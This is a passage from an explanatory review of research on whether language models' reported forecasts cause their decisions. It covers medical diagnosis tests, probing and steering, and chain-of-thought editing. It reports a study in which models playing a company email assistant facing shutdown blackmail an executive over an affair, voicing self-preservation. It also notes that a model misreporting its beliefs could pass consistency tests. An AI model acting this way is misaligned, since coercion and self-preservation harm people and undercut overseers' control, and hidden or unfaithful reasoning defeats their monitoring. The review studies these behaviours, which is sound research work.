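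This test doesn't require knowing the model's values. As with the gambles described earlier, an option's expected value is the average of its value if the patient is ill and its value if the patient is well, weighted by the forecast. The patient's description affects this average only through the forecast. If two patients have the same forecast, each option therefore has the same expected value for both, and the model should be equally likely to treat either of them. This holds even if the model doesn't always pick the best option, as long as its chance of picking each option depends only on the expected values. Selection for treatment among the 100 patients would then be random, so ill patients would be no more likely to be treated than well ones.

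The argument allows the model's values to depend on the option and on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the description. Without this restriction, any pattern of choices would pass, because a researcher could always suppose that the model values treating the patients it treats. The restriction is reasonable for a diagnosis, but it causes problems in ethics.

### Monotonicity

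Sufficiency alone is too easy to satisfy. A program that reported random probabilities and chose at random would meet the condition, because its choices would carry no information about anyone's health. Choices should also show *monotonicity*, meaning that they shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises.

With two options, the researcher only needs to check that the model diagnoses the disease more often at higher forecasts. A third option, deferring, complicates this check because a model may defer most often when its forecast is in the middle. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each option a score for how much better it becomes if the patient is ill, and check that the average score rises with the forecast. The figures in the table are invented, and the scores are 0 for ruling the disease out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it.

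| Forecast | Rules it out | Defers | Diagnoses it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.45 |
| High | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.83 |

A computer searches for any set of scores that makes the average rise, so the researchers don't have to decide how the model values deferral. If no such set exists, the choices can't come from a chooser of this kind who believes the reported forecasts. Yamin and colleagues also prove that researchers can't build a stricter test from a model's answers without assuming something about the model's values.

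### Results from four medical tasks

The tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying babies. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of task and model.

To measure the size of the failure, they predicted each patient's true condition from the model's forecast alone, then from the forecast and the choice together. The table shows how much adding the choice reduced the squared error.

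| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% | 15% |

Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. However, an average reduction of 5 per cent can occur even when there is a real difference. In the invented case of the 100 patients, the treated patients were twice as likely to be ill as the untreated, yet knowing the choice cuts the squared error only from 0.21 to 0.20, or by about 5 per cent. The reductions were larger on heart disease for every model. The reduction was reliably above zero, though, in only 8 of the 16 combinations.

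Inaccurate forecasts don't explain the failures. Sufficiency still failed in every case after the researchers recalibrated the forecasts so that each number matched how often patients with that number were ill. Patients who had the same forecast before recalibration also have the same one afterward, so recalibration can't separate the sicker patients among them from the healthier ones.

Random variation in the forecasts may explain more of the failure. When the researchers repeated a question, the reported probability typically varied by about 10 percentage points. Suppose the model would usually have reported 40 per cent for half of the 100 patients and 20 per cent for the others, but happened to report 30 per cent for all of them. If its choices followed its usual estimates, they would help identify who was more likely to be ill, even though the forecasts were identical. This could happen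 without the model systematically leaving anything out of its forecasts. Averaging many reports for each patient would show how much of the failure comes from random variation.

The results for monotonicity were better. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted in a consistent direction as the forecast rose. Six more, including all four for diabetes, were compatible with either a shift or no change, and only Llama on fever violated the condition. Llama's choices about colic followed its forecasts more closely than those of any other combination, but by the study's main statistical measure they also carried the most information about the true outcome beyond what the forecasts contained. A model's choices can therefore track its forecast even when the forecast omits much of the information behind those choices.

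### One degree of belief behind many answers

If a single reported probability is noisy, a researcher can collect many. Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts to question each of nine models on 500 cases in each of the three domains: kidney disease, Werewolf and survey experiments. Three prompts asked for a likelihood as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

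They then assumed that all 16 answers about a case depended on one hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. To test this, they estimated the number from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5.

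Capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, the numerical probability alone achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Adding a second hidden number barely changed the predictions. In these domains, a capable model's answers about a case are consistent with coming from a single estimate.

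However, 12 of the 13 decision prompts in each domain included instructions on how to decide. One instruction was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10 per cent, which amounts to asking the model to form a forecast and apply it. The high scores therefore mostly show that models can use a forecast when asked to. Only the remaining prompt, such as a plain request for a screening recommendation, let the model decide how much a given probability should count.

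Smolin and Wilder also tested for sufficiency and found that the decisions of capable models added little information about the true outcome, less than 5 per cent on their measure. This result is not directly comparable with Yamin and colleagues' apparently worse one, because Smolin and Wilder estimated the hidden belief from the decisions as well as the forecasts. Their estimate therefore already included some of the information in the decisions.

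In another of their experiments, forecasts and decisions generally predicted each other better when they continued from the same piece of reasoning than from different ones. As described earlier, a model's forecast depends partly on the reasoning it has just written, so when its forecast and choice don't match across two fresh conversations, it may simply have reasoned differently in each.

### Thresholds that differ from the instructions

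A *decision threshold* is the probability at which a model switches from one option to another. Smolin and Wilder estimated thresholds with the equation

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

where *z* is the hidden degree of belief and logit turns a probability into the logarithm of its odds. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) = −α/β, and a larger β means a sharper switch. For example, a model with a threshold of 10 per cent and a β of 2 would say yes 18 per cent of the time when *z* is 5 per cent, and 84 per cent of the time when *z* is 20 per cent.

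The researchers expressed each threshold in three ways that should lead to the same decision. For a 10 per cent threshold, they told the model to screen if the chance of disease was at least 10 per cent, told it that missing a sick patient was nine times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered it a bet that gained nine points if the patient was sick and lost one if not. If *p* is the chance of disease, the bet is worth taking when 9*p* is more than 1 − *p*, which is true when *p* is above 10 per cent.

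Of the three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. The thresholds of the weaker Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B depended on the wording. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical decision.

A model may use its forecast but apply the wrong threshold. For example, a model instructed to screen patients at a forecast of 10 per cent might instead screen them at 25 per cent. It would wrongly leave a patient with a forecast of 15 per cent unscreened, but a forecast above 25 per cent would have changed its decision.

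Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of such errors by stating the penalty for each mistake and calculating which choice the model's own forecast implied. They then gave GPT-5.5 the probability, so that it only had to apply the penalties. With a medium amount of reasoning, it reliably made the implied choice, and without reasoning it did so 87 to 90 per cent of the time. Since the reasoning version can apply the penalties correctly, when its forecast and choice disagree in separate conversations, it probably estimated the probability differently in each.

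According to Sun and colleagues, however, another 2026 paper led by Yamin found that models tend to revert to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. A doctor who says to break the promise only if recovery is at least 90 per cent likely might therefore get advice based on a lower threshold.

### Accurate internal forecasts and poor choices in games

These studies all rely on what models report. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) also examined what they could read from a model's internal activity. In their simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. The prompt lists the payoffs and the previous rounds, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. Suppose the model earns 6 points for playing A if the opponent also plays A and 2 if not, while playing B always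 earns 3. A model that expects the opponent to play A 70 per cent of the time should play A, which would earn 4.8 points on average.

The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the opponent's probabilities from three open models just before the models chose. They did the same for hidden facts in a poker game and in The Chameleon, a party game about a secret word. The probes were more accurate than the models' own reports for four of the five kinds of hidden fact. A model's reports can therefore understate the information available to it.

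The models made poor use of this information. In about 95 per cent of the simple games, the best choice given the decoded forecast would have earned more on average than the model's own play. That count includes tiny gains, because the models usually left some probability on the worse option, so the size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B's play was only 34 per cent of the way from random choice to the best possible play, and acting on the decoded forecast would have closed 96 per cent of the remaining gap. A bias towards the letter A explains part of the shortfall, since Llama chose the better option far more reliably when it was labelled A than when it was labelled B.

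Sobotka and colleagues then used activation steering to intervene on the forecasts. They pushed a model's internal activity in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent, and checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it made against such an opponent. In the simple games, the choices moved that way in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In poker, the rate for one model was close to chance. Steering had no clear effect in The Chameleon, probably because the researchers had to use a cruder direction there.

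The result for the simple games is causal evidence that an internal forecast can affect a choice, but the effect was weak. Either the models give their forecasts little weight, or the direction the probe found captures only part of the forecast they use. Sobotka and colleagues regard the second possibility as one way a model can fail to turn information into good choices. But the difference between the two matters a great deal for what drives a choice, because if the probe captured only part of the forecast, the full forecast could have a strong influence that steering didn't reveal.

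Putting the decoded forecasts into the prompt changed the models' choices more than expected from the steering results, but it didn't reliably raise their scores. Newer models did better in the simplest games. Choosing the best response to its own stated forecast would have improved GPT-5.4 mini's play in only 8.5 per cent of games with two options, but in 28.1 per cent of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly avoided the letter bias.

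Reasoning also seems to help in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where the model gpt-oss-20b had to find its way through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The researchers measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move, given what a probe could decode about the model's position. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the decoded position became less precise, so a clearer estimate can't explain the improvement.

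The fall may partly reflect the method, because Okcu and colleagues inferred the value of each position from the model's own moves. Before the model reasoned, those values predicted only 29 per cent of its moves from new positions, barely better than guessing among four directions. Individual failures are easier to interpret. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. When the researchers inserted reasoning text from other decisions, the model's moves followed that text, while editing its internal activity gave only limited control over its moves.

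### Why a match doesn't establish a cause

When a researcher asks for the forecast and the choice in separate conversations, the reported forecast can't have caused the choice, because it wasn't in the model's context when the model chose. A match can show at most that something inside the model influenced both answers, and this shared influence need not be a prediction.

Suppose the doctor writes that the three patients came in "within hours" of falling ill. The phrase's urgency might make the model more likely to advise breaking the promise, while in the other conversation its medical meaning makes the forecast more optimistic. Over many versions of the message, the model would give that advice more often as its forecast rose, and it would pass the monotonicity test. Yet it might give the same advice if the doctor said that the patients would probably die even with the drug.

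A model can also satisfy sufficiency while ignoring its forecast when it chooses. If the forecast correctly accounts for every relevant fact, a choice based on the same facts can't add any information about the outcome. Yamin and colleagues similarly note that passing both of their tests shows only that the answers could have come from someone who held the reported belief and acted on it. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

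When Sun and colleagues trained models by rewarding them only for good decisions, the decisions improved but the reported forecasts did not improve correspondingly. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to go directly from the evidence to a decision.

A match counts against one version of the justification view, in which the model adjusts its forecast to suit an answer it has already written. In a conversation that asks only for a probability, the model has written no such answer. It might still lean towards one option and make a more hopeful forecast for that reason, as people did in Liu and Ditto's studies.

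### What a moral version would need

These results make it plausible that a capable model's forecast in a moral dilemma would contain useful information about its choice, but the figures don't apply there, because a diagnosis or a game has a clear aim and no duty that competes with it. If rules override forecasts, a model's forecasts could still match its choices closely in kidney screening and poorly when a promise is at stake, so the medical results aren't evidence against that view.

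The forecasts also differ because whether a patient has heart disease doesn't depend on what the model decides, while each option in a dilemma has its own consequences. For the doctor's question, a researcher would need at least two forecasts of the three patients' chance of recovery, one if the doctor breaks the promise and one if the doctor keeps it. The first patient's prospects under each option matter too.

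Sufficiency is the harder condition to test, because it requires true outcomes and an invented dilemma has none. Researchers could use the records of past transplant patients, ask a model how likely each was to survive, and ask separately who should have received the organ. But the restriction on values causes a problem here. Suppose the model favours younger patients because it considers that fair, and its forecasts give too little weight to age. Among patients with the same forecast, those it chose would be younger and survive more often. Sufficiency would fail, even though the model hadn't based its choices on a hidden estimate of survival.

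A researcher can do without true outcomes by finding different facts that lead the model to the same forecast. The three patients might have an early infection that partly resists the drug, or a later one that responds well to it. If the model puts their chance of recovery at 70 per cent in both cases, and its other forecasts match too, its advice should be the same. If the advice reliably differs, something other than those forecasts is affecting it.

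Monotonicity is easier to test. The researcher would keep the wording of the promise fixed, vary the medical facts until the forecasts for the three patients ranged from about 10 to 90 per cent, and average several forecasts for each version. The researcher would also run the same cases without the promise, because a model that disregards its forecasts only when there is a promise should follow them when there is none. If the advice followed the forecasts in both sets, but changed at a forecast of 35 per cent without the promise and 60 per cent with it, the 25-point difference would measure how much weight the model gives the promise.

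## Whether changing the forecast in the reasoning changes the choice

The most direct test, outlined earlier, is to reverse the forecast in the model's answer to the doctor and see whether the advice changes. Researchers have been editing models' reasoning since at least 2023, but they have mostly changed sums, facts or motives. Their results depend heavily on how they made the edit.

### Cutting the reasoning short

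Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning was usually about four sentences long. They cut it off at different points, including before the first sentence, and asked for an answer straight away. If the model gives the same answer with and without the reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

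In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the first model's reasoning to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In one problem, 30 per cent of an imaginary people own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The rewrite changed the 24 per cent to 20. The first model then calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67 per cent instead of the correct 7.2. The eight sets of questions ranked in almost the same order on both tests.

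Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies less on reasoning when it can already answer confidently without it. A current model can easily predict that patients treated early will recover, so removing the forecast from its answer to the doctor might well leave the advice unchanged, even if the advice depends on a forecast the model makes without writing it down. Replacing the forecast with its opposite is more informative, because the text then contradicts whatever the model predicted internally.

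### How models respond to an edited step

A model can also read an altered sentence and reject it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers in written steps. When they changed a digit in one step, the next number the model wrote followed the change only 39 per cent of the time on average. Even near the end, where the model only had to copy the total it had just written, it copied the altered total only about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one.

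The researchers then let the model continue from the edited reasoning and sorted 60 of the continuations by hand. The table's last column gives an invented equivalent for the doctor's case, with the reasoning edited to predict failure.

| What the model did | Share | Equivalent in the doctor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Openly corrected the mistake | 73% | Writes that early infections usually respond to the drug, and advises breaking the promise |
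| Followed the mistake to a wrong total | 3% | Advises keeping the promise because the drug would fail |
| Added a step that cancelled the mistake out | 10% | Adds that a longer course would work, and advises breaking the promise |
| Left the mistake in place but gave the right total | 13% | Leaves the prediction of failure in place, and still advises breaking the promise |

The advice changes in only one of these rows, so an experimenter who recorded only the advice would usually conclude that the forecast had no effect. That conclusion could be wrong when the model openly corrects the changed forecast before repeating its advice, because the advice may depend on the forecast it restored.

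Kang and colleagues also found that an edit can change how the model arrives at its answer. They altered the model's internal activity for one reasoning step at different layers, the successive stages of its computation. Altering the middle layers usually changed the result to match, while altering earlier or later layers mostly left it the same. The researchers suggest that the early layers detect a faulty step, after which the model relies on other information. A written step might therefore influence the answer in an ordinary response but lose that influence once an experimenter edits it.

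A model has less reason to reject an altered forecast than an altered sum, but it can still use the doctor's message to return to predicting recovery.

One remedy is to use text that the model could plausibly have written at that point. Such an edit is called *on-policy*, and any other edit is *off-policy*. To make an on-policy edit, the experimenter has the model write its reasoning again many times from a chosen point, which is called *resampling*, and keeps a version that contains the required idea. Because the text so far determines the model's internal activity, continuing from that version is equivalent to the model having written it the first time.

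### Resampling in a blackmail scenario

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most thorough use of resampling on a moral choice. In its scenario, a model plays an AI assistant that handles a company's email. The assistant learns that the company will shut it down that afternoon and that the executive in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose him.

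For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. They resampled 100 continuations from every sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival").

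When a sentence is removed from a model's reasoning, the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. The researchers therefore measured *resilience*, the number of times they had to resample before the idea no longer appeared. In all four models, self-preservation statements disappeared sooner than any other kind of sentence, after about one to four rounds of resampling.

They then compared the responses when a sentence was present with the responses when its idea was absent from all the reasoning that followed. Their measure of the difference was the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

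D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

Here P(a) is the share of responses of kind *a* when the idea is absent, Q(a) is the share when the sentence is present, and the sum is over all kinds. The result is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. In the earlier invented example, replacing the forecast lowered the chance of breaking the promise from 0.80 to 0.70, so the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.028.

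Self-preservation statements scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two possible responses, a score of that size would be equivalent to the probability of one falling from 80 per cent to 78 or 77. Planning sentences, such as one proposing an email that threatens to reveal the affair, scored higher. Macar and colleagues conclude that the models blackmailed because they had recognised leverage and formed a plan, and that the statements about survival were closer to justifications. They describe this as a null finding and accept that a tendency towards self-preservation could still affect the models without relying on those sentences.

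The result for planning sentences shows less than it seems to, because a plan to threaten someone is almost the choice itself. In continuations where the plan never returns, the model has usually done something else, whatever led to the plan in the first place. Selecting continuations this way is more likely to exaggerate a sentence's effect than to hide it, so the near-zero scores for self-preservation are more convincing.

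However, those sentences state motives rather than forecasts. "My primary goal is survival" doesn't predict what blackmail would lead to. The relevant forecast would be that the executive will give in if threatened, and the study didn't label such predictions separately. A model's choice could depend on such a forecast even if its stated motive had no effect.

### On-policy and off-policy edits compared

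Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might deter a model from blackmail or, in a second scenario, from whistleblowing. Some were about alternatives, consequences, doubts or ethical concerns, and others were suggestions to pause or questions about the plan. The researchers wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model's reasoning or a different run of the same model. They obtained the on-policy sentences by resampling at the point of insertion.

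Off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models blackmailed or blew the whistle. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar when the researchers chose the insertion points at random.

Handwritten and on-policy sentences differed less in their effect on the text immediately after them than in their effect on final behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the models changed their plan after 65 per cent of handwritten sentences and 67 per cent of on-policy ones, though they ignored 25 per cent of the handwritten sentences and 11 per cent of the on-policy ones. The larger difference in final behaviour may arise later, if models drift back to their original plan after a handwritten sentence.

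On mathematics problems, the models ignored 9 per cent of handwritten sentences but 32 per cent of on-policy ones, so on-policy edits don't always have more effect than handwritten ones. Their advantage is that they test a sentence at a point where the model might have written it itself.

The inserted sentences about consequences were mostly questions, such as "But what are the potential consequences of this action?" Some published examples aren't about consequences; one is whether an email requires any action. In one run, the inserted question was whether news of the affair would affect the executive's decision. The model answered that the news might not, but that he could still back down, and the model kept its plan. The question prompted the model to make a forecast, but the researchers didn't change that forecast to see whether the plan would change too.

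### Nudged reasoning

A consideration can affect a choice through many sentences of the reasoning, in which case editing a single forecast would miss most of its effect. Macar and colleagues found this pattern with planted hints. They took 40 exam questions on which a remark about a professor's opinion made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a certain wrong answer. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached that wrong answer without mentioning the professor.

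They then removed the hint from the question and supplied the model with the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, resampling 100 times at each stage. The more of the reasoning they supplied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when it had seen the hint. That word often introduces a second look at a problem.

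The researchers call this *nudged reasoning*. They propose that the hint slightly biases which facts the model recalls and whether it reconsiders, and that this biased reasoning then produces the answer. The last few sentences of a chain of thought often state the answer, so the earlier part of the increase is better evidence.

This resembles the earlier case, in which the doctor's evident wishes raise the model's forecast and the forecast determines its advice. A nudge could also work through several smaller judgments. The model might dwell on the strength of the three patients, pass quickly over the first patient's decline and never consider a late delivery. Reversing the forecast for the three patients would leave the nudge's other effects in place.

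In another experiment, Macar and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level technology job. They used eight résumés, each under four names suggesting different combinations of gender and ethnicity. For each version, they collected 500 chains of thought, resampled once from every sentence, and measured how much each kind of sentence changed the chance of an interview.

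The sentence "But the question is whether to interview" raised one candidate's chance of an interview by 4.9 percentage points, probably because an interview is a lower bar than a job. Noting that another candidate was bilingual lowered that candidate's chance by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99 per cent of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. A forecast that appears just before the advice could be equally redundant.

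Most of the effects were small, but in a separate regression analysis, the combined differences in which kinds of sentence appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the gap between Black women and White men. The result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The sentences were assessments of candidates rather than forecasts, but hiring, like a moral dilemma, has no agreed right answer.

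### Why the tests give different answers

In other experiments with edited reasoning, the answer's dependence on the text has ranged from almost complete to almost none. Much of the difference comes from whether the model has another way to reach its answer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) wrote prompts containing facts about made-up names, so the model couldn't answer from memory. It had to follow a chain of two to six of these facts, writing down the name it reached at each step. When the researchers changed one written name, the small model Qwen3-4B gave the final answer implied by the new name 88 per cent of the time. They had worked out that answer in advance and didn't count changes to any other answer.

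Khanzadeh found almost the opposite when reversing the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92 per cent of general-knowledge questions and 96 per cent of science questions, but for only 20 per cent of mathematical ones. These figures are unreliable. The paper describes 500 questions but reports an audit of 30 chains of thought, which is too few to produce all three percentages, because 92 per cent requires at least 12 cases and 96 per cent at least 23, already a total of 35. The general contrast is still plausible, since a model can remember a scientific fact but has to work out a sum.

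Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also tried to change the answer without changing the text, by copying in the internal activity that the model produces when it writes the other name. This led to the predicted answer 77 per cent of the time, and they conclude that text edits overstate how much a model's computation depends on its written steps. However, the same technique worked only 83 per cent of the time when applied to the original fact in the prompt, so it misses some of the effect. Text edits are also the more relevant test of whether a *written* forecast matters, because they change what the model reads.

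Studies also differ in their scoring rules. For the RFEval benchmark mentioned earlier, Han and colleagues inserted flawed reasoning into 7,186 problems. In legal decisions, 70 per cent of outputs met their standard for faithfulness, compared with 28 per cent in mathematics and 24 per cent in programming. Most failures occurred because the text no longer formed a consistent argument after the insertion, for example when a model returned to the correct answer without explanation. Fewer occurred because the inserted reasoning had no influence at all.

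A model also fails under the benchmark's definitions if it points out the planted flaw and returns to its original position, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. Kang and colleagues treat the same behaviour as a possible sign of genuine reasoning. Part of the gap between law and mathematics may therefore reflect how easily a model can spot a mistake in each. The benchmark includes no moral dilemmas, but they are probably closer to the legal questions.

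Repetition within the reasoning can also hide a forecast's effect on the choice. Suppose the model writes to the doctor that "early infections respond well to this drug" and later that "the three would probably recover". If the experimenter reverses only the second sentence, the first can still support the same advice. Zhao, Sun and colleagues, writing on the forum LessWrong, call this an "or" relationship, since either sentence is enough. In an "and" relationship, the answer needs both sentences, so changing either one should alter it.

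To detect both kinds, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, alter each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered as well. Each time, they measure how much altering the step changes the model's confidence in its original answer. The *True-Thinking Score* is the average size of the two changes:

TTS = ½ × ( |change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered| )

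In the doctor's case, reversing the second sentence might lower the chance of the original advice by only 0.02 if the first sentence is unchanged, but by 0.30 if the first is also reversed. The score would be the average of the two, 0.16. A researcher who made only the first comparison would conclude that the forecast was irrelevant.

Even on this fairer measure, many steps have almost no effect. On competition mathematics, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35 per cent of steps from the much larger Kimi K2.6. Zhao and colleagues call such steps "decorative". When they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another large model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, it kept most of its accuracy.

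These percentages don't carry over to moral reasoning, because the edits were small random changes to numbers. As the earlier threshold example showed, a small change to a forecast may not change the advice, even if the forecast fully determines the advice.

### The closest experiment on moral dilemmas

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, includes a test that replaces a model's whole chain of thought. For 30 dilemmas, human experts wrote an argument for each of the two possible actions. The researchers recorded which action each of three models chose after its own reasoning. They then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument and asked the model to choose again.

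The models changed their choice 81 to 92 per cent of the time when the expert argued for the other action, but only 1 to 10 per cent of the time when the expert argued for the action they had already chosen. The unfamiliar style of the text therefore can't explain most of the changes. DeepSeek-R1 changed its choice most often in both conditions.

This result shows that the text in the reasoning can determine a moral choice. If the models had chosen an action in advance and ignored their reasoning, the experts' arguments would have made little difference. The arguments were off-policy, yet they had a far larger effect than the handwritten sentences in the blackmail scenario. This is probably because they replaced all of the model's reasoning, and the model had to answer before it could reason further and object.

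But an argument for an action contains more than a forecast. It may also include appeals to duty, objections to the alternative and a conclusion, and the model may simply adopt the conclusion. The experiment also doesn't show what produced the original choices. A model may follow an expert's argument when given one, but otherwise choose an action first and then write reasons to fit it.

No published experiment appears to have reversed only the predicted outcome in a model's reasoning about an ethical dilemma. *Moral Safety in LLMs* put the consequences in the prompt, and the edits described above changed sums, names, motives or whole arguments.

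### An experiment that would isolate the forecast

The missing experiment needs dilemmas that don't state their outcomes. MoralChain, a set of 12,000 short stories in *Ulterior Motives* (2026), could supply them. It labels the moral norm, the two possible actions and their consequences separately, so the experimenter could withhold the consequences and have the model predict them. But each story contrasts a moral action with an immoral one, so the experimenter would have to select stories in which following the norm leads to the worse result, or rewrite stories so that it does.

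In the doctor's case, the experimenter would resample the reasoning from just before the forecast and look for versions that predict failure. If the model almost never predicts failure for an early infection, the experimenter could use a moderately advanced one, which would make both predictions plausible. The replacement must change only the prediction. "The drug would probably fail, so the doctor should keep the promise" wouldn't be a fair test because it also contains the advice. People or another model should check the meaning of each replacement, because an automatic similarity score may not distinguish "will recover" from "will not recover", which share most of their words.

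The experimenter also needs to know in advance which advice should follow from the new forecast. Asking the model what its choice depends on isn't reliable. *Before Normative and Moral Alignment* reports that models drew diagrams of what should influence decisions about admissions and loan defaults, then often violated those diagrams in later decisions made without them. A better method is to put the new forecast in the doctor's message, for example as a specialist's estimate that the patients have a 20 per cent chance of recovery, and see what the model advises. This also shows how large an effect to expect. If the advice stays the same, the experimenter can't use that dilemma to test whether the forecast matters.

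The results might look like these invented ones, where the reasoning predicts recovery unless the table says otherwise.

| Version | Chance of advising the doctor to break the promise |
|---|---|
| Forecast of recovery in different words | 0.78 |
| Added sentence about an irrelevant detail | 0.77 |
| Added sentence stressing the duty to keep promises | 0.60 |
| Added forecast that the first patient will die even with the drug | 0.90 |
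| Forecast of failure for the three patients | 0.48 |
| Low chance of recovery stated in the doctor's message | 0.18 |

Stating the low chance in the message lowers the figure by 0.60, from 0.78 to 0.18. Reversing the forecast in the reasoning lowers it half as much, by 0.30. The irrelevant detail has almost no effect, so the falls aren't simply the result of changing the text. The sentence about duty, which states a norm, lowers the figure by 0.18, less than reversing the forecast does.

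The gloomy forecast about the first patient tests whether the model responds to a prediction's content or only to its tone. If the first patient will die anyway, the doctor has more reason to treat the three, so the model should be more likely to break the promise. A model that became more cautious after any mention of death would break the promise less often in both cases.

With 100 continuations of each version, the estimated difference between two versions is typically off by about 7 percentage points when the chances are near one half. The experimenter would therefore have to combine many dilemmas or collect several hundred continuations of each.

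Finally, the experimenter has to check whether the model restores the original forecast. In one set of runs, the model would give its advice immediately after the edit, and in another it would continue reasoning first. If the advice changes only in the first set, the experimenter can read the reasoning in the second to see whether the model openly corrected the forecast or returned to its earlier advice without explanation. Discarding every response in which the original, hopeful forecast came back would bias the result, because the remaining responses might differ in other ways too. It would be better to resample each passage where the forecast returns until it no longer appears, as in the test of resilience.

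The advice might also stay the same even though the model never writes the hopeful forecast again. The experimenter could then ask, at the end of the same conversation, how likely the three patients are to recover. If the model answers 80 per cent, the edit probably changed the text but not the model's prediction, and that unwritten prediction may still have driven the advice. If it answers 20 per cent and still recommends breaking the promise, but recommended keeping it when the doctor's message gave the same figure, its own forecast had little influence on its choice.

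## What inconsistent moral judgments show about forecasts

Suppose the model receives the doctor's case twice, once in the doctor's own words and once as a story about a colleague. It advises breaking the promise in the first version and keeping it in the second, even though the patients' prospects are the same in both. Researchers have found many reversals like this, but none of the studies described below recorded the model's forecast for each version, so they can't show that its forecasts had nothing to do with its advice.

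### What a reversal can show

In the earlier example, the model should advise breaking the promise if its forecast of recovery is above 60 per cent. An experimenter could ask for the forecast in each version. If it is 80 per cent both times, the forecast alone didn't determine the advice. If it is 80 per cent for the doctor's own words and 45 per cent for the story, the rewording changed the forecast, which could explain why the advice changed. The forecast would then be unreliable, but it might still drive the advice.

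Forecasts may still influence the advice even if the advice changes between versions while the forecast stays the same. The story might raise the model's threshold from 60 to 85 per cent, so that a forecast of 80 per cent would lead to different advice in the two versions and a forecast of 95 per cent would lead to the same advice. Varying the medical facts within each version, as in the test of monotonicity, would reveal this shift.

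### Rewording real disputes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) studied rewording in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged the posts. They blamed the writer, the other party, both or neither, or gave no verdict, and added a short explanation. Another model then rewrote the posts in 11 ways meant to preserve the underlying conflict, and the four models judged the new versions.

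| Kind of change | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | An added sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | The writer becomes "the main person" in a story | 24.3% |

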